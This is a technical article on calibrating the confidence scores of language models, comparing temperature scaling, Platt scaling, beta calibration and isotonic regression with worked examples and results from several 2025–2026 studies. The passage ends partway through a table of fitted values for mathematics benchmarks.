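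| T | Scaled confidence | Observed log loss | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.655 | 0.325 |
| 1.5 | 0.81 | 0.574 | 0.483 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.562 | 0.562 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.576 | 0.630 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.593 | 0.657 |

The observed loss is lowest at T = 2, where it equals the loss expected under the model's own probabilities. The observed loss is higher than expected at lower temperatures, where the model is overconfident, and lower than expected at higher temperatures.

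Mattei and Loureiro prove that the two losses are equal at the best temperature for any calibration set. For right-or-wrong answers the proof is short. Let xᵢ be the log-odds of answer i before scaling, qᵢ its scaled confidence, and yᵢ its outcome, 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Setting the derivative of the log loss to zero gives

sum over answers of xᵢ(yᵢ − qᵢ) = 0

The expected loss minus the observed loss, added up over all answers, is the same sum divided by T, so it is zero at the same point.

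Minimizing log loss over all 200 questions gives a temperature of 1.72, a compromise between the two groups. It turns 0.9 into 0.78, about 3 points too high, and 0.99 into 0.935, 1.5 points too low. These errors balance in the equation because each is weighted by the log-odds of the original confidence, and the log-odds of 0.99 are about twice those of 0.9. The average confidence after scaling is 0.858, slightly above the accuracy of 0.85. Mattei and Loureiro describe an alternative rule from Clarté and colleagues, who choose the temperature at which average confidence equals accuracy, which here would be about 1.80.

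The minimum is easy to find because log loss is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of 1/T, so a search that keeps moving downhill can't get stuck anywhere else. The function is convex because its second derivative is the average variance of the logits under the scaled probabilities, and a variance can't be negative. Guo and colleagues needed about 10 steps of a standard optimizer. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) uses 30 steps of bisection, which repeatedly halves the range that contains the minimum.

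Fitting a single parameter also takes few labelled questions. Khan and Misri fitted one temperature to each of four types of question. The ECE, averaged over the types, was 0.143 before correction, 0.089 with 10 calibration questions per type and 0.078 with up to 320. These figures are optimistic for new data because the same language model wrote all the questions and labels. When Khan and Misri held out each of their seven question sets in turn, the error after correction was 0.099, versus 0.073 when they split the questions at random.

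### A calibration set without errors

If the model answers every calibration question correctly, lowering the temperature T always raises the confidence of the right answers and reduces the log loss. The best fit is therefore T = 0, which gives every future answer a confidence of 1.

An accurate model can easily make no errors on a small sample. In the experiments of Ma and colleagues, Qwen3-8B solved 97.2% of the SVAMP problems, so a random sample of 50 of them would contain no errors about 24% of the time. A single error rules out T = 0 but leaves the estimate very uncertain. For example, Laya answered 24 of 25 yes-or-no questions correctly, and the fitted temperature was 0.47 with a 95% interval from 0.20 to 0.88. The lower end of that interval was the smallest value Khan and Misri allowed.

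The obvious remedy is to collect more questions, preferably harder ones like those the model will face in use. Mattei and Loureiro suggest requiring T to be at least 1, so that scaling can never raise confidence. This is safe for an overconfident model, but it prevents scaling from correcting underconfidence.

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues mix the scaled probabilities with a uniform distribution. With N calibration questions, the scaled probabilities get a weight of N/(N + 1) and the uniform distribution gets 1/(N + 1). For 50 questions with four options each, no confidence can then exceed about 0.985, even at T = 0. The cap rises as the calibration set grows, which makes sense because 5,000 correct answers in a row are much better evidence of near-certainty than 50. The researchers report that this change slightly improves log loss.

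### From Cox's test to neural networks

Mattei and Loureiro trace temperature scaling to a 1958 paper by the statistician David Cox, who wanted to test whether probability forecasts agreed with yes-or-no outcomes. Cox's test fits a logistic regression that predicts the log-odds of the outcome from the log-odds of the forecast. Its slope corresponds to 1/T. A slope above 1 means the forecasts "do not vary enough", in Cox's words, and a slope below 1 means they "vary too much". The model with 75 right answers at a confidence of 0.9 has a slope of 0.5.

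Medical researchers still use this slope to check models that predict disease, and usually call it the "calibration slope". Stevens and Poppe (2019), in *Validation of clinical prediction models*, point out that Cox called it a measure of spread and did not use the word calibration. They argue that a slope of 1 does not show that a model is calibrated. To demonstrate this, they added 30 mm Hg to every prediction from a formula for the difference between clinic and home blood pressure readings. The new predictions were too high for every patient, but the slope was still 1.015. Of 33 medical papers they reviewed, 17 reported the slope as their only measure of calibration.

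A fitted temperature of 1 means only that no other temperature would do better. In the example with 200 questions, fitting a second temperature to the scaled confidences would give exactly 1, although both groups are still slightly miscalibrated. Mattei and Loureiro's claim that a slope of 1 implies perfect calibration is therefore too strong.

Guo and colleagues applied temperature scaling to modern neural networks in 2017. They knew of no earlier use of it for calibration, although physicists had long used the same formula and other machine learning researchers had used it to train small networks to imitate large ones. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, temperature scaling reduced the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.53% to 1.26%, while the classification error stayed at 27.83%.

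The network had already been trained to minimize log loss, the same quantity that temperature scaling minimizes. Guo and colleagues attribute the large improvement from the second fit to overfitting in the first, which used the training images. Once a network classifies almost all of those correctly, it can reduce its training loss further only by becoming more confident. Late in training, they saw log loss on test images rise while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%. Temperature scaling fits only one parameter, and does so on fresh images, so it has little room to overfit. Mattei and Loureiro caution that overfitting may not be the whole explanation, because in theoretical work on simpler models, calibration doesn't steadily worsen as parameters are added.

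Guo and colleagues also tried a version with a separate multiplier for each category. The fitted multipliers were nearly equal, which suggests that most of the miscalibration in these networks was a matter of scale. On a set of Reuters news articles where the ECE was already low, temperature scaling raised it slightly, from 0.85% to 0.91%. A much larger comparison, *CalArena* (2026), again found that smooth calibration functions do better than those based on bins.

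### What changing the temperature does to a distribution

Mattei and Loureiro collect three mathematical results about how temperature scaling can change a model's probabilities. Two were already known in other fields, and the third is new.

Raising the temperature spreads the probabilities more evenly across the options. The usual measure of spread is entropy, −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_K log p_K), which is zero when one option has all the probability and highest when all options are equal. Entropy never falls when T rises. A stronger result is that the combined probability of the k most likely options never rises, for any k. In the example with logits 2, 1 and 0, going from T = 1 to T = 2 lowers the probability of the top option from 0.665 to 0.506 and that of the top two together from 0.910 to 0.814. A temperature above 1 therefore can't make the model more confident in its first choice on any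 question.

A temperature above 1 makes the distribution for each question more even, but it can make the average over questions less even. Suppose a model gives "yes" probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 on three questions, which average 0.5. At T = 2 these become 0.75, 0.40 and 0.40, and the average rises to 0.51. Anyone who uses the probabilities to estimate how common each answer is should check those estimates again after scaling.

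**Temperature scaling gives the distribution closest to the original among those with the required entropy.** Closeness is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(q/p) under the new distribution q, where p is the original. One of the paper's examples has probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 and a target entropy of 0.9. Temperature scaling reaches the target at T = 2.7, with probabilities of 0.62, 0.26 and 0.12. Mixing the original with a uniform distribution reaches the same entropy with probabilities of 0.64, 0.20 and 0.16, but its divergence from the original is 0.38, compared with 0.34 for temperature scaling.

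Temperature scaling is therefore a conservative correction if we trust the model's ranking of the options and distrust only its overall certainty. But the theorem takes the target entropy as given. It doesn't show that the corrected probabilities are true, and a different measure of closeness would generally lead to a different correction.

**Temperature scaling is the only linear rescaling that never changes the predicted option.** A general linear rescaling, known as matrix scaling, replaces each logit with a weighted sum of all the logits plus a constant. With 100 options, it has 10,100 parameters. Mattei and Loureiro prove that if such a rescaling keeps the same predicted option for every possible set of logits, it gives the same probabilities as temperature scaling.

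This freedom can harm both accuracy and calibration. In experiments by Guo and colleagues on CIFAR-100, matrix scaling raised the error of the 110-layer network from 27.83% to 38.77%, and its ECE was 25.49%, worse than with no correction. The calibration set of 5,000 images was too small for so many parameters. Later researchers have made matrix scaling competitive by penalizing large departures from simpler solutions. But to add flexibility without any risk to accuracy, a method has to be nonlinear, for example by letting the temperature vary with the input.

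When confidence is the probability that an answer is right, the two options are "right" and "wrong". Temperature scaling never changes which option is more probable, so it never moves a confidence across 0.5. Platt scaling can do so because it adds a constant.

### Calibration temperature and sampling temperature

The temperature setting in a chatbot or programming interface uses the same formula for another purpose. At each step, the software divides the logits of all possible next tokens by the sampling temperature, then draws a token at random from the resulting probabilities. Users set this temperature to taste, usually to make the text more or less varied. The calibration temperature is chosen using questions with known answers. When applied to an answer's confidence, it changes the confidence value without changing the text.

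Wang, Szarvas and colleagues ran their experiments on stated label probabilities at sampling temperatures of 0 and 1, and fitted a calibration temperature each time.

| Task | Sampling temperature | Claude 2 | Claude 3 Sonnet | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 2 labels | 0 | 1.12 | 0.64 | 1.39 |
| | 1 | 1.17 | 0.63 | 1.42 |
| Emotions, 6 labels | 0 | 1.26 | 0.83 | 1.75 |
| | 1 | 1.26 | 0.88 | 1.73 |
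| Requests to a voice assistant, 60 labels | 0 | 1.53 | 1.67 | 1.65 |
| | 1 | 1.60 | 1.33 | 1.64 |

In eight of the nine pairs, changing the sampling temperature shifted the fitted calibration temperature by 0.07 or less. The model and the task had much larger effects. Signals other than stated confidence may be less stable. For instance, agreement between repeated answers depends directly on how random the sampling is, so its calibration temperature should be refitted whenever the sampling temperature changes.

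Applying a higher temperature token by token is also not guaranteed to spread probability more evenly over whole texts. Mattei and Loureiro demonstrate this with a toy language model that writes two tokens, each 0 or 1. The first token is 1 with probability 0.51. After a 1, the second token is 1 with probability 0.51, and after a 0, it is 0 with probability 0.99. The entropies below are calculated from these three probabilities.

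| Sampling temperature | Probability that the first token is 1 | Entropy of the two-token text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.687 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 1.077 |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 1.067 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 1.053 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 1.074 |
| 2 | 0.505 | 1.194 |

Between temperatures of 0.1 and 0.5, raising the temperature makes the text less varied. The probabilities for the first token become more even, so the model starts less often with a 1, the only start that leads to an uncertain second token. After a 0, the second token is still nearly certain at these temperatures. At higher temperatures, the second token after a 0 also starts to vary, and the total entropy rises again.

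If we instead raised the probability of each complete text to the power 1/T and renormalized, entropy would always rise with T, as it does for a classifier. This is impractical with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, which allows 10⁵⁰ possible texts of only ten tokens, so software scales each token's distribution separately.

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proves that applying temperature to each token produces a different distribution from applying it to complete texts. At low temperatures, token-by-token scaling favours tokens with many moderately likely continuations over tokens with a single very likely one. In a toy model, the most likely text is 00, with a probability of 0.485. At T = 0.5, scaling complete texts raises this to 0.64, but scaling each token lowers it slightly to 0.480. As the temperature approaches zero, token-by-token scaling pushes the probability of 11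 towards 1, although it was originally only 0.26.

The drop in entropy in the toy model is small, and Mattei and Loureiro leave open how often real language models behave this way. For calibration, it is safer to apply the temperature to a single distribution, such as the probabilities of "True" and "False" or of a list of options, because the guarantees hold there. Applying a temperature to every token of a long answer can raise or lower the probability of the whole answer, so the effect on confidence has to be measured.

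## When is a single temperature not enough?

Temperature scaling multiplies every log-odds by the same positive number, 1/T, so it can't correct a model whose confidence needs to move from one side of one half to the other, or one that needs different multipliers at different confidence levels. Functions with more parameters can fix both problems. However, if a model gives nearly the same confidence to every answer, its confidence may contain little information for any function to use.

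### Confidence stuck above one half

Suppose a model gives a confidence of 0.90 on 50 calibration questions and gets 30% right, and a confidence of 0.99 on another 50 and gets 50% right. Both confidences have positive log-odds, and dividing them by T keeps them positive, so the scaled confidences stay above 0.5. The log loss keeps falling as T rises, so no finite temperature minimizes it. In the limit, every answer has a confidence of 0.5 but only 40% are right, so the ECE is still 0.10.

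Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, proves a general bound. If a model gives every answer a confidence above one half but is right less than half the time, then for every temperature

ECE ≥ mean scaled confidence − accuracy > 0.5 − accuracy

The scaled confidences all stay above one half, so their mean does too. The ECE is a weighted average of the absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy in each bin. An average of absolute values is never smaller than the absolute value of the average, so the ECE is at least the absolute difference between mean confidence and overall accuracy.

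A model of this kind that is right 25% of the time therefore has an ECE above 0.25 at any temperature. The same limit can affect part of a model's confidence range even if its overall accuracy is high. For example, if a model is right on only 40% of the answers it gives with 0.6 confidence, no temperature can calibrate its confidence in those answers.

### Platt scaling

Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by a slope a and adds a constant b:

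corrected confidence = σ(a × logit(c) + b)

Temperature scaling is the special case of Platt scaling with a = 1/T and b = 0. John Platt published the general method in 1999 for support vector machines, which are classifiers whose scores are not probabilities.

Suppose a model gives 50 answers with a confidence of 0.90 and gets 60% of them right, then gives another 50 with a confidence of 0.99 and gets 80% right. To match confidence to accuracy, the first group would need a temperature of 5.4 and the second 3.3. The single temperature with the lowest log loss over both groups is about 3.7.

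Platt scaling can fit both groups exactly. The log-odds are 2.20 and 4.60 for the two confidences, and 0.41 and 1.39 for the two accuracies. The slope is (1.39 − 0.41)/(4.60 − 2.20) = 0.41, and the constant is 0.41 − 0.41 × 2.20 = −0.49.

| Confidence | Share right | After temperature scaling | After Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

A function with two parameters can be fitted exactly at any two confidence levels, so the exact fit is no evidence that the function is right at other levels. It maps 0.77 to 0.50 and 0.50 to 0.38, although the model never gave a confidence of 0.77 or 0.50 on the calibration questions.

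Fitting Platt scaling by log loss also makes the constant b depend on how difficult the calibration questions are. The derivative of the loss with respect to b is zero only when the average corrected confidence equals the accuracy on the calibration set. If those questions are easier or harder than the ones the model faces in use, the correction can make its confidence too high or too low.

### Curves and steps

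Platt scaling assumes that the log-odds of being right are a linear function of the log-odds of the model's confidence. Suppose the model above also gives a confidence of 0.60 on 50 questions and gets 30% of them right. The three groups no longer lie on a line, and the best fit has a slope of 0.53 and a constant of −0.95.

Beta calibration, which Kull, Silva Filho and Flach introduced in 2017, allows a curve:

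corrected log-odds = a × log c − b × log(1 − c) + m

If a = b, this is Platt scaling. Because log c changes most at low confidences and log(1 − c) at high ones, separate coefficients can correct the two ends by different amounts. With a = 1.90, b = 0.35 and m = −0.19, the curve passes through all three groups.

| Confidence | Share right | Temperature (T = 3.9) | Platt | Beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
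| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

Histogram binning divides the confidence range into fixed bins and replaces each confidence with the share of calibration answers in its bin that were right, so the corrected confidence changes in steps rather than along a smooth curve. Isotonic regression also produces steps, but it chooses their boundaries from the data, and its corrected confidence never falls as the raw confidence rises. To fit it, we sort the calibration answers by confidence and merge neighbouring groups wherever the higher-confidence group has the lower accuracy. Suppose a model gets 14 of 20 answers right at a confidence of 0.80, 12 of 20 at 0.85 and 16 of 20 at 0.90. Accuracy falls between the first two groups, so isotonic regression merges them and gives both a corrected confidence of 0.65, their combined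 accuracy.

Histogram binning and isotonic regression can fit almost any pattern of miscalibration, but they need enough answers in each bin or step to estimate its accuracy. With 20 answers in a bin and a true accuracy of 70%, the standard error is about 10 percentage points. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, chose Platt scaling as their main method partly because these two methods are prone to overfitting on test collections of the size usual in software engineering.

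### Which corrections preserve the ranking

A correction that is a strictly increasing function of confidence keeps answers in the same order and leaves tied answers tied. AUROC depends only on this ranking, including ties, so the correction can't change it.

The same argument applies to a system that answers only when its corrected confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise passes the question to a person. Each such threshold keeps the answers above some point in the ranking, and a threshold on the raw confidence can keep exactly the same ones. Correction lets us read the threshold as a probability of being right, but Shen concludes that it does not change the available combinations of coverage (the share of questions the system answers) and risk (the share of those answers that are wrong).

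| Method | Fitted parameters | Can move a confidence across one half | Preserves the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | No | Always |
| Platt scaling | 2 | Yes | If the slope is positive |
| Beta calibration | 3 | Yes | If a and b are positive |
| Histogram binning | One per bin | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| Isotonic regression | One per step | Yes | Never reverses it, but creates ties |

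This result applies to answers from a single model corrected by a single function. If two models have different functions, correction can change which model's answer has the higher confidence.

Isotonic regression loses information through ties. In the example above, it assigns the same confidence to answers that started at 0.80 and 0.85. This loses nothing useful on the calibration questions, because the 0.85 group did worse. But a difference of two right answers out of 20 could easily be chance, and if the original order holds on new questions, the tie removes a real distinction. Ties also leave fewer thresholds to choose from. In Shen's experiments, isotonic regression reduced an average of 20.2 distinct confidence levels to 5.3, and sometimes to one.

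### Eleven small models on two tasks

Shen tested these limits on 11 open models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model chose an answer and stated its confidence as a whole number. The questions came from ARC-Challenge, which covers grade-school science, and TruthfulQA, which has wrong options based on common misconceptions. The correct option always came first in the version of TruthfulQA that Shen used, so Shen shuffled the options. Shen used 200 questions from each dataset for calibration, which left 1,271 test questions for ARC and 617 for TruthfulQA.

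The fitted temperature reached 100, the highest value Shen allowed, for eight of the 22 combinations of model and task. All eight had accuracy below 50%.

| Model | Task | Accuracy | 0.5 − accuracy | ECE before correction | ECE, temperature | ECE, Platt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | ARC | 0.337 | 0.163 | 0.497 | 0.168 | 0.022 |
| | TruthfulQA | 0.224 | 0.276 | 0.631 | 0.283 | 0.060 |
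| Qwen2.5-1.5B | TruthfulQA | 0.429 | 0.071 | 0.412 | 0.101 | 0.116 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | ARC | 0.264 | 0.236 | 0.546 | 0.240 | 0.070 |
| | TruthfulQA | 0.248 | 0.252 | 0.539 | 0.254 | 0.073 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | TruthfulQA | 0.416 | 0.084 | 0.425 | 0.089 | 0.036 |
| Gemma3-1B | ARC | 0.255 | 0.245 | 0.687 | 0.262 | 0.030 |
| | TruthfulQA | 0.237 | 0.263 | 0.675 | 0.278 | 0.088 |

Five of the eight ended within one percentage point of the bound, and the other three were 1.5 to 3.0 points above it. The cap on the temperature may explain part of the excess. For example, if a stated 100% is clipped to 0.999999, dividing its log-odds by 100 still gives a confidence of 0.53.

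Platt scaling had a lower ECE than temperature scaling in seven of these eight cases. The two methods were much closer in the other 14 combinations, where Platt scaling was better in eight and temperature scaling in five, with one tie. For Qwen2.5-3B on ARC, a temperature alone cut the ECE from 0.229 to 0.014. For Qwen2.5-14B on ARC, the ECE was only 0.023 before correction, and every correction raised it slightly. The paper is therefore wrong to state that Platt scaling beats temperature scaling in every case, although Platt scaling's advantage is large where the bound applies.

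The close results are weaker evidence about the methods than the large gaps are. Shen chose the temperature with the lowest ECE on the calibration set, but fitted Platt scaling by logistic regression, which minimizes log loss. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Accuracy measured on 200 questions has a standard error of about three percentage points, which affects the constant in Platt scaling. The bound holds regardless of how the temperature is chosen.

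Isotonic regression had the lower ECE in 12 of the 22 combinations, Platt scaling had the lower ECE in seven, and the two tied in three. Shen still preferred Platt scaling because its slope was positive in all 22 fits, so it kept every distinct confidence level.

The median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 in every combination, while accuracy ranged from 22% to 92%. Larger models were better calibrated mainly because their accuracy rose towards the confidence levels already seen in small models. Individual models used several confidence levels, but these did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, with AUROC ranging from 0.468 to 0.655. Gemma3-12B answered 89.2% of ARC questions correctly, but its AUROC was only 0.509.

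A low ECE after Platt scaling can be misleading. Gemma3-1B's ECE on ARC fell to 0.030, but its AUROC was 0.516, so its corrected confidence was hardly more useful for finding errors than a constant score.

### Can these models earn a risk guarantee?

Shen also asked whether a model's confidence could be used to guarantee that at most 20% of the answers it gives without human review are wrong. If a confidence threshold keeps n calibration answers and k of them are wrong, the Clopper–Pearson bound is the error rate at which k or fewer errors would have a 5% probability. We can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below this bound, provided that new questions come from the same distribution as the calibration questions. Trying several thresholds makes it more likely that one looks safe by luck, so the method divides the 5% by the number of thresholds tried.

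With 20 possible thresholds and 200 answers kept, a 20% limit on the error rate allows at most 24 errors (12%), and a 10% limit allows at most 8 (4%).

Three of the 22 combinations qualified at the 20% limit.

| Model | Task | Test questions answered | Errors among these |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | ARC | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ARC | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | TruthfulQA | 43.6% | 14.2% |

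None qualified at 10%. Qwen2.5-14B's test error on ARC was below 10%, but 200 calibration questions were too few to guarantee it. The others didn't fail to qualify because of poor calibration, since Platt scaling with a positive slope doesn't change which answers a threshold can keep. The same three would have qualified with their raw confidence.

The thresholds also failed to transfer between tasks. Shen chose thresholds for five models on ARC and applied them to TruthfulQA. Without calibration, all five models exceeded the 20% limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. Fitting a separate temperature for each task reduced the excess for Gemma3-12B from 12.6 points to 0.9. The excess for Llama-3.1-8B stayed near 30 points because the model's confidence hardly separated right answers from wrong ones.

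### Other comparisons of calibration methods

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, compared four methods for calibrating the stated confidence of two 3-billion-parameter models. The models answered each question and then gave a confidence from 0 to 99. The questions came from PopQA and NQOpen, which contain factual questions with free-form answers, and MMLU, which contains multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. The researchers fitted each method's function on half of the answers and measured the ECE on the other half.

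| Correction | Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA | Qwen2.5-3B, NQOpen | Llama-3.2-3B, NQOpen | Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.568 | 0.555 | 0.507 | 0.176 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.302 | 0.304 | 0.245 | 0.021 |
| Platt scaling | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.036 | 0.026 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.075 | 0.054 | 0.057 | 0.078 |
| Histogram binning | 0.147 | 0.033 | 0.191 | 0.232 |

On the free-form questions, Platt scaling did far better than temperature scaling. Shen's bound gives an ECE of 0.30 for a model with 20% accuracy, so temperature scaling's limit at one half probably explains much of the difference. On MMLU, temperature scaling had the lowest ECE of the four methods.

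Histogram binning made calibration worse on MMLU. This is hard to attribute to overfitting, because each half contained about 7,000 answers, enough to estimate the accuracy of well-filled bins to within a point or two. The two halves may have differed, or the implementation may have had a problem. The paper gives no explanation, so these figures are weak evidence against histogram binning in general.

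Lin and colleagues compared the same four methods on code revised by language models, using the two strongest models for each task. They used the lowest token probability in each revision as the confidence score. For CodeLlama-70B's bug repairs, counted as correct only if they matched the reference solution exactly, the ECE was 0.18 with temperature scaling and 0.04 or 0.05 with the other three methods.

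The order reversed when the same model revised code in response to reviewers' comments. Temperature scaling had an ECE of 0.09, and the other three methods had 0.20 or 0.21. The calibration examples came from a different collection than the test examples, and the researchers found that the two collections differed in content. The reversal probably happened because the other three methods match average confidence to accuracy on the calibration set, which was a poor guide to accuracy on the test set. Temperature scaling has less freedom to do this. Temperature scaling's corrected confidences also covered a narrower range, filling four bins of width 0.1 compared with seven for Platt scaling.

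Lin and colleagues then grouped similar examples into clusters and fitted Platt scaling separately to each cluster. They also counted a revision as correct if it brought the code closer to the reference solution. By that measure, the ECE for CodeLlama-7B on reviewers' comments fell from 0.25 to 0.10, but they reported the cluster settings that gave the best results, so the improvement is probably somewhat overstated.

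Larger models can benefit from all of these functions. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (Nikas, Subramani and Mueller, 2026) applied temperature scaling, Platt scaling, beta calibration and isotonic regression to Llama-3.3-70B, using the probabilities of the answer letters for multiple-choice questions and the sequence probability for free-form answers. The methods substantially reduced calibration error, and combining them with fine-tuning often reduced it further. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so it can also change how the model ranks its answers.

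### Confidence that hardly varies

If a model gives every answer the same confidence, the best corrected value is its overall accuracy, which may change on a different set of questions.

Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, gives an example. Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model that takes images and text, chose among four names for the food in a photograph. The test used 100 photographs, unaltered and with six kinds of damage at three levels of severity. The model's average stated confidence was between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions. Its accuracy was 99% on the unaltered photographs but only 22% in severe low light, where its average stated confidence was 0.87.

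The temperature fitted to unaltered photographs was 0.50, which raises a confidence of 0.90 to 0.988. Applying it cut the ECE on unaltered photographs from 0.090 to 0.002, but raised it in severe low light from 0.650 to 0.756. Platt scaling or isotonic regression would have had the same problem, because the stated confidence gave almost no indication that the photographs had become unreadable.

The average probability of the answer's tokens was more informative than stated confidence. In moderately low light, where the model was right 92% of the time, the AUROC was 0.92 for token probabilities (95% interval 0.83 to 0.99) and 0.61 for stated confidence, though these estimates rest on only about eight errors. In severe low light, where errors were most common, the AUROC for token probabilities fell to 0.62, with an interval that included chance.

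Token probabilities can also cluster near 1. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, tested up to 20 models on science and mathematics questions. Many instruction-tuned models put nearly all their probability on one answer letter, and many gave P(True) values close to 1 whether the answer was right or wrong. They warn that ECE can still be low if the typical confidence happens to be near the model's accuracy. They conclude that such models have lost any signal that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, and that recalibration can't restore it.

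That conclusion is right for equal scores, but scores that look equal on a chart may still differ. Confidences of 0.99 and 0.9999 fall in the same bin, yet their log-odds are 4.6 and 9.2. If answers with the higher score are correct more often, Platt scaling can use the difference, unless rounding has removed it. Müller and colleagues judged the signals mainly by calibration plots and not by AUROC, so their main analysis doesn't show how much ranking information remained.

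The code revision study shows how a function can fail to use available information. Lin and colleagues applied Platt scaling to two scores averaged over the whole revision, the sequence probability and the arithmetic mean of the token probabilities. For most models, the distributions of these scores for right and wrong revisions were only 0.01 to 0.03 apart. After Platt scaling, all of a model's confidences often fell into a single bin of width 0.1. For repairs of security flaws, judged by automated checks, this happened for 8 of 14 models with the sequence probability and 11 with the arithmetic mean.

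Both scores still ranked revisions to some extent, and for revisions based on reviewers' comments, they did so better than the lowest token probability. The trouble was partly that Lin and colleagues applied Platt scaling to the probabilities themselves instead of their log-odds, with a penalty on large slopes. Suppose revisions with a score of 0.98 are right 40% of the time and those with 0.99 are right 60% of the time. Fitting this difference takes a slope of 81 on the probability scale but only 1.15 on the log-odds scale. The penalty strongly discourages a slope of 81 but hardly affects one of 1.15.

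Using the lowest token probability as the signal also helped. It separated right from wrong bug repairs by 0.13 to 0.26, and its corrected confidences covered five to nine bins. Before choosing a more flexible function, it is therefore useful to measure the AUROC of the unrounded raw signal. If the AUROC is well above 0.5 but the corrected confidences are nearly constant, the problem is the function or its scale. If it is close to 0.5, the model needs a different confidence signal.

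## Why does each model need its own transformation?

A correction fitted to one model's confidence can be useless or harmful for another model. Per-model temperature scaling therefore gives every model m its own temperature, T(m):

corrected confidence = σ(logit(c) / T(m))

Here c is the raw confidence from model m. If a program uses several signals, each combination of model and signal gets its own temperature T(m, s), because a model's stated confidence and its P(True) can be wrong by different amounts. The most detailed version also has a separate temperature for each task, T(m, s, k). Platt scaling extends in the same way, with a slope and a constant for each combination.

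### How correction can reverse the order of two models

Suppose two models answer the same question differently. Model A gives a confidence of 0.9 and has a fitted temperature of 2, while Model B gives 0.8 and has a fitted temperature of 0.5.

| Model | Raw confidence | Odds | Temperature | Corrected odds | Corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 9 | 2 | 3 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.8 | 4 | 0.5 | 16 | 0.94 |

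A program that picks the more confident answer would choose A's before correction and B's afterwards. A would need a raw confidence of 0.996 to reach 0.94 after correction. B's corrected confidence is higher than A's at any B temperature below 1.26, so the reversal doesn't require an exact estimate of that temperature.

Giving each model its own temperature leaves AUROC the same for either model alone, but can change it for a mixture of answers from both. A single temperature for both models could never reverse the order of their answers when ranked by confidence. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) describes making the confidences of different models comparable as a main benefit of calibration.

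Temperatures as low as B's occur in practice, as with the 0.50 that Ferdous fitted to Qwen2-VL-2B.

### Four models reading the same texts

In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Akbar, Platnick and colleagues (2026) fitted one temperature per model to stated probabilities. Four models read short comments about transport policy in a fictional town and rated from 0 to 1 how strongly each supported expanding rail over keeping roads. One person had labelled 100 comments on the same scale. The researchers used 80 to fit the temperatures and 20 to test them.

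| Model | Fitted temperature | A stated 0.9 becomes | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-mini | 1.89 | 0.76 | 0.101 | 0.052 |
| gpt-5.4 | 2.15 | 0.74 | 0.103 | 0.046 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 1.51 | 0.81 | 0.040 | 0.034 |
| claude-sonnet-4-6 | 1.69 | 0.79 | 0.081 | 0.033 |

All four temperatures are above 1, and most of the correction is the same for all four models. A shared temperature of 1.8 would turn 0.9 into 0.77, which is within four percentage points of every value in the table. The experiment used only 20 test comments, too few to show whether separate temperatures work better than a shared one.

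The errors that remained after this correction differed between models. In the full simulation, one instance of a model wrote a comment from an assigned opinion and another instance read it. The GPT models exaggerated opinions in both directions, Llama-4-Scout shifted every opinion towards keeping roads, and Claude mainly exaggerated opinions in favour of roads. Llama-4-Scout would need the constant in Platt scaling, because a temperature can't correct a shift in one direction. Claude would need a curve such as the one used in beta calibration.

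### Fitted values for five models on mathematics problems

Ma and colleagues fitted separate corrections to each of their five models on GSM8K, GSMHard and SVAMP. They fitted a temperature that rescales the token logits to correct the probabilities of the final answer's tokens, and they used Platt scaling to correct P(True). The last column shows the result of applying each fitted slope and constant to a P(True) of 0.9.

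| Model | Dataset | Answer-token temperature | P(True) slope | P(True) constant | P(True) of 0.9 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 1.82 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| | GSMHard | 2.37 | 0.57 | −1.74 | 0.38 |
| | SVAMP | 1.91 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GSM8K | 1.74 | 0.65 | 1.07 | 0.92 |
| | GSMHard | 2.27 | 0.79 | −1.36 | 0.59 |
| | SVAMP | 1.79 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
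| DeepSeek-R1-8B | GSM8K | 1.68 | 0.054 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| | GSMHard | 2.15 | 0.065 | −1.29 | 0.24 |
| | SVAMP | 1.67 | 0.022 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
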